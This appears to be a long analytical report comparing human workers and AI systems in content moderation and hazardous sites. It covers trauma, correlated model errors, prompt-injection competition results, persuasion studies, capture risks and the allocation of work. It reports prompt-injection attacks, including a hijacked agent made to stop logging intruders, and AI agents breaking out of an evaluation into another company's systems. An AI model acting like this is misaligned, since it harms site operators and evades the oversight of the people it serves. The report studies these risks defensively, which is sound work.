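Meta says that in its tests the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. But its employees told the Guardian that the systems remove legitimate posts and struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts could be accurate, since the average over all posts can improve while results in, say, Swahili get worse. To settle this, Meta would have to publish error rates by language. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*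 (2026) reports that one monitoring group counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, but that count doesn't show how many were mistakes.

TikTok has also cut moderators as it moves towards AI. LBC's *TikTok whistleblower warns AI moderation risks a 'generation’s mental health'* reports that the company cut 400 in London in December 2025, followed by 300 trust and safety jobs in Ireland, and then announced that it would dismiss all 250 moderators in Nashville. Lynda Ouazar, who lost her job in London, had helped to train the AI, which she says the company presented as a way to shield moderators from the worst content. She says people and the AI judged the same footage, and each week her team concluded that the AI was improving but not ready. This is one former employee's account, but the trial she describes is sensible if the company acts on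 the result.

### The people who still see the worst material

In the summer of 2026, a blogger harmed himself during a TikTok livestream. According to the company, its AI correctly flagged the video within minutes, but a human moderator still had to watch it and got an error message when trying to remove it. The stream stayed up for about 15 minutes.

AI exposes some people to disturbing material. As companies automate routine labelling, they leave human workers with more of the sensitive items, according to *Locating Risk* (2025). Content moderators only have to review material that others have made. Red-teamers, who test AI systems by trying to make them misbehave, have to think up ways to produce disturbing content and then document the results, as *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes.

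Automation can therefore reduce total exposure while increasing it for the workers who remain. Suppose 100 moderators review 50,000 posts a day, of which 5,000 are graphic, so each sees 50 graphic posts. An AI system takes over 90% of the work but passes on the 1,000 hardest graphic posts, and the company keeps ten moderators. Total exposure falls by 80%, but each remaining moderator, still reviewing 500 posts a day, now sees 100 graphic ones, twice as many as before. ICRP's reason for limiting each worker's radiation dose as well as the total applies here, and a company could cap the number of graphic posts per person before it cuts staff.

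### Could the AI system be harmed?

If an AI system could suffer, giving it traumatic work might move the harm from people to the system instead of ending it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues that there is a realistic chance some AI systems will soon have interests of their own, because nobody knows what makes a being conscious and some serious theories would allow for a conscious machine. Companies need not believe that this has happened to start preparing for it. The report asks them to acknowledge that the issue is serious, assess their systems for relevant features, and prepare policies for treating such systems appropriately.

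Sceptics doubt that running the right program is enough to make a machine feel anything. The philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched, and a simulation of pain may hurt nobody either. Some hold that feeling depends on having a body to keep alive. Sceptics also note that language models learned from text in which people often describe their feelings, so the models would produce such descriptions whether or not they felt anything. Concern for machines could also draw money and attention away from human moderators, whose distress is not in doubt.

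Recent experiments have made the question more concrete but have not answered it. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear or sadness. When they amplified this pattern in specially trained models, the models chose harmful actions, such as deleting a user's photographs, in 50% to 94% of trials, compared with at most 5% otherwise.

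In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added the same pattern to three models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The largest model named pain in none of 2,880 trials, but a simple statistical tool could detect the pattern in the models' internal activity almost perfectly. The pattern also affected the largest model's choices. When it could either delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials, compared with at most 29% under a sadness pattern.

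A sceptic can reply that a pattern labelled "pain" may not be painful. Ferrara found no words for physical pain in 160 completions that models wrote under his various patterns, and the pain pattern mostly produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless". But a model's failure to report a problem isn't evidence that nothing is wrong, since these models didn't report a state that was changing their behaviour. For the same reason, a site can't establish that a model is fit for work by asking it.

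In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, largely as a precaution in case the models can be harmed. Ending a chat does little harm, but if a moderation system could decline the worst videos, people would have to watch them instead.

When a company assigns this work, it should for now give known harm to people far more weight than possible harm to a model. It can still take precautions for the model, such as not running it on a violent video ten times when once is enough.

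### Distressing text and later answers

Distressing input can also make a model less accurate, which is a separate problem from welfare. Ben-Zion and colleagues reported in 2025 that after reading accounts of traumatic events, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire written for people. *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023) links a similar effect to biased answers. Both effects could occur without the model feeling anything, because a language model's answer depends on all the text in its input, including text irrelevant to the question.

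Both papers used models that developers have since replaced, and a questionnaire score is weak evidence of errors on the job. A company can test its own system by having it judge the same 500 ordinary posts twice, once after 100 violent posts and once after 100 recipes. If the answers differ, the company can start a new session for every post. Human moderators cannot clear their memories this way, and those in Gauthier and colleagues' international sample reported an average of 13 unwanted memories of their work in two weeks.

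The "pain" experiments don't show that moderation has this effect. The researchers inserted the pattern by hand, and Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported that it responds to harm aimed at the model and not to a user's suffering. (Ferrara's measurements supported this in some layers of the models and contradicted it in others.)

### Tired people and fast machines

People make more mistakes when they are tired, frightened or bored. These causes are familiar, so employers can shorten shifts, rotate staff or watch for warning signs. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that slower reactions could show when a moderator needs a break. A model doesn't tire, so it processes the thousandth photograph of the day the same way as the first.

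A model's mistakes are harder to anticipate than a person's. Ouazar complains that TikTok's AI couldn't distinguish someone holding a knife to cook from someone holding one to commit a crime. Few people would confuse the two, so a supervisor might not think to check for that mistake. A language model can also state a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, without the hesitation that might prompt a colleague to look again. CNSC, ONR and NRC say that an AI failure may also spread through a plant in unexpected ways, which would undermine the usual analysis of how one fault leads to another.

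A machine's judgement can also be useful when it differs from a person's. Meta describes a system that stopped an account theft after detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. A human reviewer would probably have found each of these harmless on its own.

At the same error rate, a faster worker makes more mistakes before anyone notices. Suppose an inspector judges 30 photographs an hour and a model judges 3,600, and each gets 1% wrong. If a supervisor discovers the problem after eight hours, the inspector has made two or three mistakes and the model has made 288. That may be acceptable if each mistake only puts a photograph in the wrong folder, but if each one opens a valve, the site should limit how many valves the system can open before somebody checks.

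### When every copy fails together

Suppose 100 inspectors each have a 1% chance of making a particular mistake on a given day, and their mistakes are independent. On average, one inspector makes the mistake each day. The chance that ten or more make it on the same day is about one in 13 million.

Suppose 100 copies of one model replace 100 people who together average one mistake a day. The copies share a flaw that some condition, such as a certain kind of glare, triggers on 1% of days. The average is still one mistake a day, but there are no mistakes on 99 days out of 100 and 100 mistakes on the remaining day. This is called a common-cause failure, and it can't be predicted from an average error rate.

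Most real cases lie between these extremes. If *n* workers or machines each fail with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between the failures of any two, the variance of the number of failures is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

Variance measures how far the daily number of failures tends to stray from the average. With 100 machines, a correlation of only 0.1 between machines makes the variance about eleven times as large as it would be if the failures were independent.

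Whether it matters that failures happen together depends on how a site copes with them. If each failure wastes ten minutes, 100 in one day waste no more time than one a day for 100 days. But a site with two rescue crews could handle one stuck robot a day but not 100 at once. Similarly, a power grid with only enough spare capacity to replace one lost plant can't cover the loss of several at the same time.

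Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. Buying the software was a reasonable choice for each organisation, but it left them all vulnerable to the same fault. A site that runs many copies of an AI model can reduce the danger by updating a few machines first and waiting before it updates the rest, although this won't expose a flaw that only appears in rare conditions.

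People's errors aren't fully independent either. Inspectors who learned from the same wrong manual will all miss the same leak, and a whole crew may be exhausted after the same night shift. The fair comparison is therefore between how strongly people's errors are correlated and how strongly machines' errors are. But inspectors differ in eyesight, experience and habits, whereas identical copies of a model usually differ only in their inputs.

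### Different models, similar mistakes

Language models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so buying from several companies helps less than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models on standard tests. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. This was predictable for two related models from Meta, which did so 97% of the time. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both erred, with no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so buying the two best models may be a poor way to get independent answers.

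*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer to such a question. But on one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more 36 of them did.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether a vote could overcome the problem. Fifteen models answered questions about Colombian law. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others outvoted it too often. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

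These results show that a site shouldn't assume one model will catch another's mistakes. They don't show that models' errors are more correlated than those of human experts, which would require giving both the same questions. The tests are multiple-choice, and such tests often include a tempting wrong option that might fool people too. If 37 models agree on an answer, the answer key itself may be wrong.

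Adding a second model can improve safety much less if it misses the same leaks as the first. Suppose the invented AI system that misses 40 of every 1,000 leaks is paired with a model that has the same record. If their misses were independent, both models would miss 1.6 leaks per 1,000 on average. If the second model misses 60% of the leaks that the first one misses, both would miss 24. A site can estimate this overlap by testing the second model on leaks the first one missed.

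CNSC, ONR and NRC recommend protecting a plant with several independent layers that work in different ways. By that standard, an air monitor is a better backup for a camera system than a second one, because glare that hides a leak from both camera systems won't stop the monitor from detecting radioactive dust.

### Does danger make a worker careful?

Some people also argue for keeping a worker in the room because an inspector who breathes the dust has a strong motive to find the leak, and a machine lacks that motive. The argument is plausible for dangers that a worker can see, such as a cracked ladder. It is weaker for radiation, which people can't feel and which may cause cancer decades later.

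Fear can also make people worse at a job, and may have contributed to the misplaced pipes at Fukushima. Avoidance is another common response to distress. Gauthier and colleagues link avoidant coping to worse symptoms. Avoidance can also impair the work, because a moderator who looks away from a video may miss the detail that identifies a victim.

The argument also depends on the assumption that what is safe for the worker is safe for everyone else, which Martin Cook's remark about NATO's high-flying crews in Kosovo calls into question. An inspector in a contaminated room has a good reason to finish quickly, but the people living nearby are safer if he takes his time. Operators in a control room far from the hazard face little personal danger, so their care must come from something else, such as training, conscience or fear of losing their jobs.

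A site could test the claim that danger makes inspectors more careful by having the same inspectors examine some rooms in person and others through a robot's cameras, with harmless fake leaks in both. If they find more leaks in person, the site would still need to work out whether danger made them more careful or they just saw and heard more. If the latter, better cameras and microphones could fix the problem without exposing anyone to danger.

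Workers can refuse to enter a dangerous area, and a site loses that safeguard when robots replace them. European law protects employees who leave an area because of serious and imminent danger, and managers learn from a refusal that something is wrong. A robot will enter a room that any experienced inspector would have avoided, unless engineers have given it a rule for stopping. Before the inspectors move to other jobs, site managers should ask them what would have made them turn back, and write those conditions into the robot's operating limits.

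## How do people and machines differ in how they can be captured?

An adversary who controls an inspector or a robot can choose when and where to do harm, whereas accidents happen at random. Pashby (2026), in *UK’s nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats*, reports that the British government's National Risk Register now treats cyber-attacks on nuclear sites as part of a wider category of malicious attack, and warns that AI makes them easier to launch. The plant operator EDF replied that the register describes a disruption to normal operations while people check the safety systems, not a safety risk. Rob Demain, who runs a cybersecurity firm, told Pashby that planners now assume an attacker may already have a way in through someone with legitimate access. An AI agent also has legitimate access, so an attacker could use it as another kind of insider.

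### A captured pilot and a captured drone

In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. It put him on trial, held him for 21 months and exchanged him for a Soviet spy. In December 2011 Iran obtained an American RQ-170, a stealth spy drone, largely intact, but there was no pilot to put on trial or exchange. Iran claimed to have taken control of the drone electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction.

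A captor can use a hostage to pressure a family, an employer or a government, and a rescue attempt may lead to more deaths. If a drone is captured, its owner can accept the loss. This difference is a strong reason to send machines where people might be captured.

A drone does give its captor more to study. Powers could reveal only what he knew and was willing to say, whereas engineers can take a drone apart and examine it for years. Iran later displayed drones shaped like the RQ-170, and Israel said one it shot down in 2018 was based on the American design, though a similar shape doesn't show that Iran copied the electronics. In December 2025 the United States deployed a cheap attack drone called LUCAS to the Middle East, and American officials likewise said its design came from studying a captured Iranian Shahed.

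Even an ordinary inspection robot at a chemical works may carry maps, video and a password for the site's network. The site's operators should work out what a thief would learn from the robot, as well as what it would cost to replace.

### Stealing secrets and copying models

A worker who sells secrets can pass on only part of what they know, and much of their skill can't be written down. Someone who copies a model's files gets the whole model. The owner still has the original, so nothing appears to be missing. The thief can then use the model, or try attacks on it in private until one works. If the site uses a model that its developer sells to the public, an attacker can often test attacks on it without stealing anything.

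The data behind a model can be as valuable to attackers as the model. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine security agencies from seven countries warn that collecting a plant's operating data in one place can help attackers plan a more precise attack on its equipment. Such data can remain useful long after it is stolen, because a site can't change the layout of its pipes as easily as it can change a password.

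### Deceiving, bribing and threatening people

An adversary can also control a worker who remains at their post, by lying to them, paying them or threatening them. Rates of bribery and coercion are hard to measure, because researchers can't threaten people in experiments and successful bribes tend to stay secret. Deception is easier to measure, because many employers test their staff with fake phishing messages, which try to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password.

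Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of a large Californian healthcare organisation in 2023. Every employee received one fake phishing message a month for eight months. The share of recipients who clicked on the link ranged from 1.8% for the least effective message to 30.8% for the most effective. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth 56% had clicked at least once.

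Training made little difference. The organisation randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to none, and the trained groups failed only 1.7 percentage points less often on average. Employees saw the training only after they clicked a link, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

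*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a better result. During a year-long company programme, the failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter, but at least 35.5% of employees fell for a message at some point. Ho and colleagues note that failure rates can also fall because later messages are easier to spot, so they want every such study to include an untrained comparison group. It is reasonable for a hazardous site to train its staff, but it should still expect some to be deceived.

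### Hijacking a model through what it reads

The closest equivalent for a language-model agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file. CISA and the other agencies list prompt injection among the risks of using AI in industrial control, where it can lead to physical danger and to attacks that spread from one system to the next.

Government institutes have helped to measure how often indirect prompt injection works. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with partners including AI developers, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the AI centre of the American standards agency NIST. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in simulated tasks. For most tasks, an attempt counted as successful only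 if the agent took a particular harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers still hijacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. The attackers could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually wouldn't have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks made in a single exchange. They did not test attackers who adapt over several exchanges.

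*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models. They succeeded more than 62,000 times in about 1.8 million attempts, and got every model to commit every kind of violation they were aiming for. Such results go out of date quickly as attacks and models improve. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has rerun its newer competition several times.

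Some recent models are much harder to hijack. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results for attackers with up to 15 attempts at each task. Attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test of Opus 5 in a web browser, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with attackers succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. The figures come from Anthropic's report on its own model, although Gray Swan designed the test with 15 attempts.

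A model's resistance to capture also depends on where it works. The news site VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. VentureBeat also reports that single attempts against a later model, Opus 4.8, succeeded 7.03% of the time in coding tasks, or 2.09% with safeguards. Either the newer model was less resistant or the attacks had improved. A site therefore needs the attack success rate for its own model version, tools and safeguards.

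A vendor's claim to have tested an agent against thousands of attacks may also be weaker evidence of security than it seems. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained two versions of a small model to resist attacks, each on a different collection. They then tried new attacks on 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak. The attacks succeeded in up to 47.5% of the tasks against the version trained on 7,132 attacks, and in at most 27.5% against the version trained on 4,282. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated a few attacks in different words.

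### What happens when attackers keep trying

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100). An agent that reads hundreds of messages from strangers can therefore be poorly protected even if its failure rate would be excellent in an exam.

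The table compares this formula with measured results. The Opus 4.5 results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and involve especially strong attacks. The others are the figures Schneier and VentureBeat quote.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
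| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

(Opus 4.5 also reaches 63%, but only by coincidence, since it started from 4.7%.)

The measured figures are lower than the formula predicts, probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others, and a hundred attempts at a hard one may all fail. The formula can also underestimate an attacker's success, because the attacker may learn from each failure. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout their competition, with little sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

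Repetition works against people too. Suppose an attacker needs just one employee to click on a message. If each employee has a 10% chance of clicking and the attacker sends it to 50 of them, the chance that at least one clicks is about 99.5%.

### Why the two sets of rates aren't comparable

About 10% of employees fell for the typical fake message in Ho and colleagues' study, while a single attack on Opus 5 worked 0.2% of the time. The tests measured different things, so we can't conclude that the model is 50 times harder to fool.

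The employees received messages written in advance for thousands of people. The models in the public competitions faced skilled attackers who were competing for prizes and could keep revising their attempts. Employees failed by clicking a link, which is only the first step of an attack, whereas a model usually failed only by completing a harmful action. The healthcare organisation also stopped its email filters from blocking the fake messages, so the human rates are for people without one of their normal protections.

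*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compares people and models on a more similar task. People fall for about 9% to 20% of phishing messages in simulations, while some AI agents that handled email failed more than 97% of the time when their standing instructions had been deliberately optimised to make them fail. Nobody ran an equivalent search for the worst instructions a manager could give to people, so the gap may overstate how much worse the models are.

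A site could compare its staff and its AI agent fairly by giving both the same inbox, authority and attackers, and counting how often each completes the same harmful action. This test would still leave out bribery and threats, which work only on people.

### Changing a worker's mind gradually

Someone who reviews extremist videos every day may come to agree with them. In a related study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far one conversation can change a person's opinion. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again.

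The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had prepared and could win cash prizes. Of the participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at increasing donations to a charity.

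The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When restricted to human message lengths and writing speeds, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims.

Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is somewhat reassuring about a single exposure, but a moderator sees new material every working day, and the experiments did not test daily exposure. The participants were also volunteers discussing ordinary policies with a partner who replied, which is quite different from watching propaganda.

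The results apply more directly to people who supervise AI. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with harmful goals could influence the people meant to check it. An attacker who hijacks an AI adviser in a control room might also use it to win over the operator. Short answers that leave the operator time to think might reduce this danger, since the AI systems lost their advantage at human speed.

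Unlike a person, a model starts each new session unchanged unless its developer retrains it. Text can still affect its answers within a session, as the experiments with traumatic stories showed. The influence can last longer if the agent keeps notes and rereads them, or if the developer trains the next version on material the model reviewed. A company could check both models and moderators for lasting influence by running the earlier test on ordinary posts before and after they spend a month reviewing propaganda.

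### Threats, resets and copies

An AI system has no family to threaten or debts to pay off, but the technicians who maintain it do, and they become more attractive targets. A gang that bribes one inspector controls that person's reports, but bribing the technician who updates a hundred inspection robots may give it control of all their reports.

A site can also recover a machine more completely than a person, by ending the session, reloading the approved version and reading a record of everything the system received. An employer can't do this with an inspector whose family is in danger, and may never find out why he started reporting rooms as clean. But a reset doesn't remove the machine's weakness, so the same attack may work again.

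An attacker's biggest advantage against an AI system is the chance to practice. Someone who tries to bribe inspectors may go to prison after the first refusal, but an attacker can fail thousands of times on a private copy of a model without anyone knowing. Once an attack works, it may work on every other copy.

An attack that works on one model may also work on others. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on other models, where their success rates ranged from 44% to 81% by model. Attacks that differed by only a few words succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Conventional malicious software also spreads through AI tools. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes a 2026 campaign that compromised more than 170 software packages in its first wave and exploited coding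 assistants from several companies.

A threatened person may confide in a colleague, and someone who clicked on a malicious link may realise the mistake and report it (though many hide it). A hijacked agent may carry on as if nothing had happened. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, an expert from the security company Check Point describes a business that used AI agents to search its security records for signs of attack. Intruders got an agent to stop recording their activity and later to resume its normal work, so the attack went unnoticed. This is one vendor's anecdote, but it shows why a site shouldn't rely on an agent to report its own capture.

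### Assume capture, then limit the damage

The expected loss from capture is *qL*, where *q* is the probability that an adversary captures the worker or machine and *L* is the worst loss that could follow. A site can rarely estimate *q*, which may approach 1 for a machine that attackers can keep trying to hijack. But the expected loss can't exceed *L*, because *q* can't exceed 1. A site that can tolerate *L* therefore doesn't need to know how likely capture is.

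The site can therefore test a role by assuming that an adversary already controls the system and listing everything the adversary could do with it. The site then reduces the role's authority until the worst item on the list is tolerable. The table applies this test to an agent that plans inspections of the contaminated room.

| What the agent can do | What a captor could do | Reduced authority |
|---|---|---|
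| Read every survey of the site | Learn where hazardous material is | Read surveys of this room only |
| Choose which surfaces to swab | Leave a leak unexamined | Add surfaces to a fixed list |
| Send the robot anywhere | Ram a pipe or block an exit | Use approved routes only |
| Issue entry permits | Send people in without protection | Draft permits for a person to check against a radiation monitor |

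The site should base its list on the system's permissions, not its intended job. A researcher at Ox Security, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, says of hijacking that "the agent already has the permissions it needs." CISA and the other agencies note that language models typically work on business networks, while narrower predictive models work closer to a plant's equipment. Someone who hijacks a model on the business network may steal data or mislead people, but can't use the model to open a valve unless the site has given it a way to do so.

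The test also works when there is no captor, because a list of what a system could do under hostile control doesn't depend on why the system does harm. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without an outside attacker directing them.

The site should apply the same test to people. A coerced inspector could report a contaminated room as clean, so a second person or an independent monitor should confirm any reading that others will rely on. For machines, the site also has to add up the losses that all copies of a model could cause. Suppose a power company uses 100 copies of one model, and each can disconnect 10 megawatts of demand. The company could tolerate losing control of one copy, but someone who captured all of them could disconnect 1,000 megawatts at once, roughly the output of a large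 nuclear reactor.

Some useful roles require enough authority to do great harm if the person or system holding it is captured. An airline pilot, for example, could kill everyone on board, and limiting the pilot's authority enough to prevent that would also prevent the pilot from flying. Airlines accept this risk because pilots very rarely do such a thing and capturing one pilot doesn't capture the rest. Giving an AI system similar authority would require strong evidence that it would very rarely cause such harm and that capturing one instance wouldn't capture the others. Reducing authority also fails when the captor wants the system to do nothing. For example, a building needs a second fire alarm in case someone hijacks the first and keeps it silent.

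### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler version of the test for language-model agents. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent to have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes input that might be untrustworthy.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

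An agent that needs all three must not work autonomously. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must have another reliable way to check them.

The rule works by removing one of the steps that lead from a hostile message to serious damage. Suppose the inspection agent reads contractors' reports (A), has access to the site's records (B) and can send out the robot (C). The site could remove A by letting the agent read only reports from the site's own staff, remove B by keeping it away from the records and any sensitive equipment, or remove C by having a person send out the robot. Meta also lets an agent switch between combinations during a session if a hostile message still can't lead to serious damage. For example, an agent could search the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files.

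The rule is a good first check because developers can apply it before they know how often attacks succeed. But Meta warns that it doesn't cover ordinary mistakes or excessive permissions, and that it can fail if a person approves a warning without reading it. Meta describes it as a supplement to established security principles, such as giving a system only the access it needs.

The rule also depends on correctly judging which inputs are trustworthy. A report from the site's own staff may include text copied from a contractor, and a bribed employee can write a hostile report. The rule doesn't measure severity either, so an agent that can open a drain and one that can release chlorine both have property C.

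Misinformation in an agent's answer can be fatal at a hazardous site. Meta counts it among the less serious results of prompt injection, which may be true for an email assistant. An agent that reads contractors' reports and the site's records, but can only answer questions, complies with the rule because it has just two of the properties. If an attacker makes it describe a contaminated room as clean, an inspector may go in without a respirator.

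## How should the work be divided between the AI system and people?

Meta's Rule of Two falls back on a person who approves what an AI agent does, and many other safety arrangements do the same. Whether this works depends on what the person has to do, what they can see and how much time they have. Engineers use the term "function allocation" for deciding who does which part of a job, and they were studying it long before AI systems learned from data.

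In a hypothetical example, a site stores flammable gas in a tank, and the pressure rises when the sun warms the tank. A spring-loaded relief valve opens automatically at 10 bar, but it releases a lot of gas at once, so staff prefer to vent small amounts earlier, when nobody is downwind. They want an AI system to recommend when to vent, and an operator will decide whether to open the vent valve.

### What each does better

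In 1951 a team led by the American psychologist Paul Fitts drew up a list for the designers of air traffic control. They judged machines better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating, and doing many things at once. They judged people better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts learned long ago, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement.

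Parts of the list are out of date, since AI systems now recognise many patterns better than people do. The list still gives a sensible first answer for the tank. The AI system can recalculate the pressure forecast every second, while the operator may notice that a contractor has parked a van beside the vent.

The list treats a job as a set of separate tasks, though. If a site gives the machine every task it does better, the remaining tasks go to the operator, and together they may not make a job that anyone can do well.

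### Four stages and ten levels

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed dividing a job into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. At the tank they would look like this:

1. **Gathering information:** sensors measure the pressure, the temperature and the wind.
2. **Analysing it:** software forecasts when the pressure will reach 10 bar.
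3. **Deciding:** someone or something chooses to vent at ten past two.
4. **Acting:** the valve opens.

The proposed AI system does the second stage and part of the third. A site that finds this too risky could limit the system to the second stage, so that the operator sees a forecast but no recommendation.

Parasuraman and his co-authors also used a ten-level scale for how far a machine takes over a decision. At level 1 the person gets no help, and at level 10 the machine decides everything and ignores the person. For the tank, the important difference is between levels 5 and 6. A level 5 system opens the valve only if the operator approves, while a level 6 system opens it unless she objects within a set time. The two look almost identical while she is at the desk, but if she has gone to deal with a fire alarm, only the level 6 system releases gas.

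### What automation leaves for people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why automating most of a job can make the rest harder. Designers automate what they can because they consider the operator unreliable. They leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and people do both badly.

After about half an hour, even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An operator who has to take over needs skills that fade without practice, and she gets little because the machine normally does the work. She also needs to know what the process has been doing for the past few minutes, which is easy to lose track of when the machine is in control. Because the machine tends to fail in unusual conditions, the emergency is often harder than the work she used to do every day.

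Bainbridge concludes that a very reliable system may need the most spending on operator training, because its operators get the least practice. Buying a reliable AI system may therefore raise a site's training costs rather than reduce them. In *HAIF*, a proposed method for managing teams that use AI, Bara (2026) notes that researchers have documented the loss of skill through lack of practice in aviation and healthcare. He expects experienced staff to catch AI errors at first, then slowly get worse at it without anyone noticing.

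### Three ways to classify the same role

Several schemes try to turn these ideas into rules. Applied to the gas tank, three of them give different answers.

#### The nuclear regulators' four regions

The chart by CNSC, ONR and NRC has four numbered regions and two axes, one for the significance of a failure and one for the amount of autonomy. Regions one and two are for failures with little or no effect on safety, and systems in region two have more autonomy. If the tank held compressed air, the system that recommends venting would belong in region one.

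When the gas is flammable, the AI system's role belongs in region three or four, depending on whether the operator has time to check a recommendation. If the pressure is 9 bar and rising by 0.05 bar a minute, she has 20 minutes before the relief valve opens at 10 bar. She can read a separate gauge and look at the camera, so the role is in region three and the regulators want a robust checking process. If a nearby fire makes the pressure rise by 0.5 bar a minute, she has only two minutes. She might need 30 seconds to notice the alert and a minute to check it, and the valve she then opens might take another 45 seconds. That totals two and a quarter minutes, which is too long, so the role moves to region four even though the software and her job description haven't changed.

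#### Usage levels A1 to D

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, take a different approach in their technical report TR 5469, which India has adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Their approach is based on how the AI system is connected to the safety function, the part of the plant that prevents an accident when something goes wrong.

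| Usage level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works inside such a system but can't make its decisions automatically, for example in diagnostics |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop such a system, which can (B1) or can't (B2) then make automated decisions |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
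| D | Is outside the safety function and can't affect it, because engineers have separated the two |

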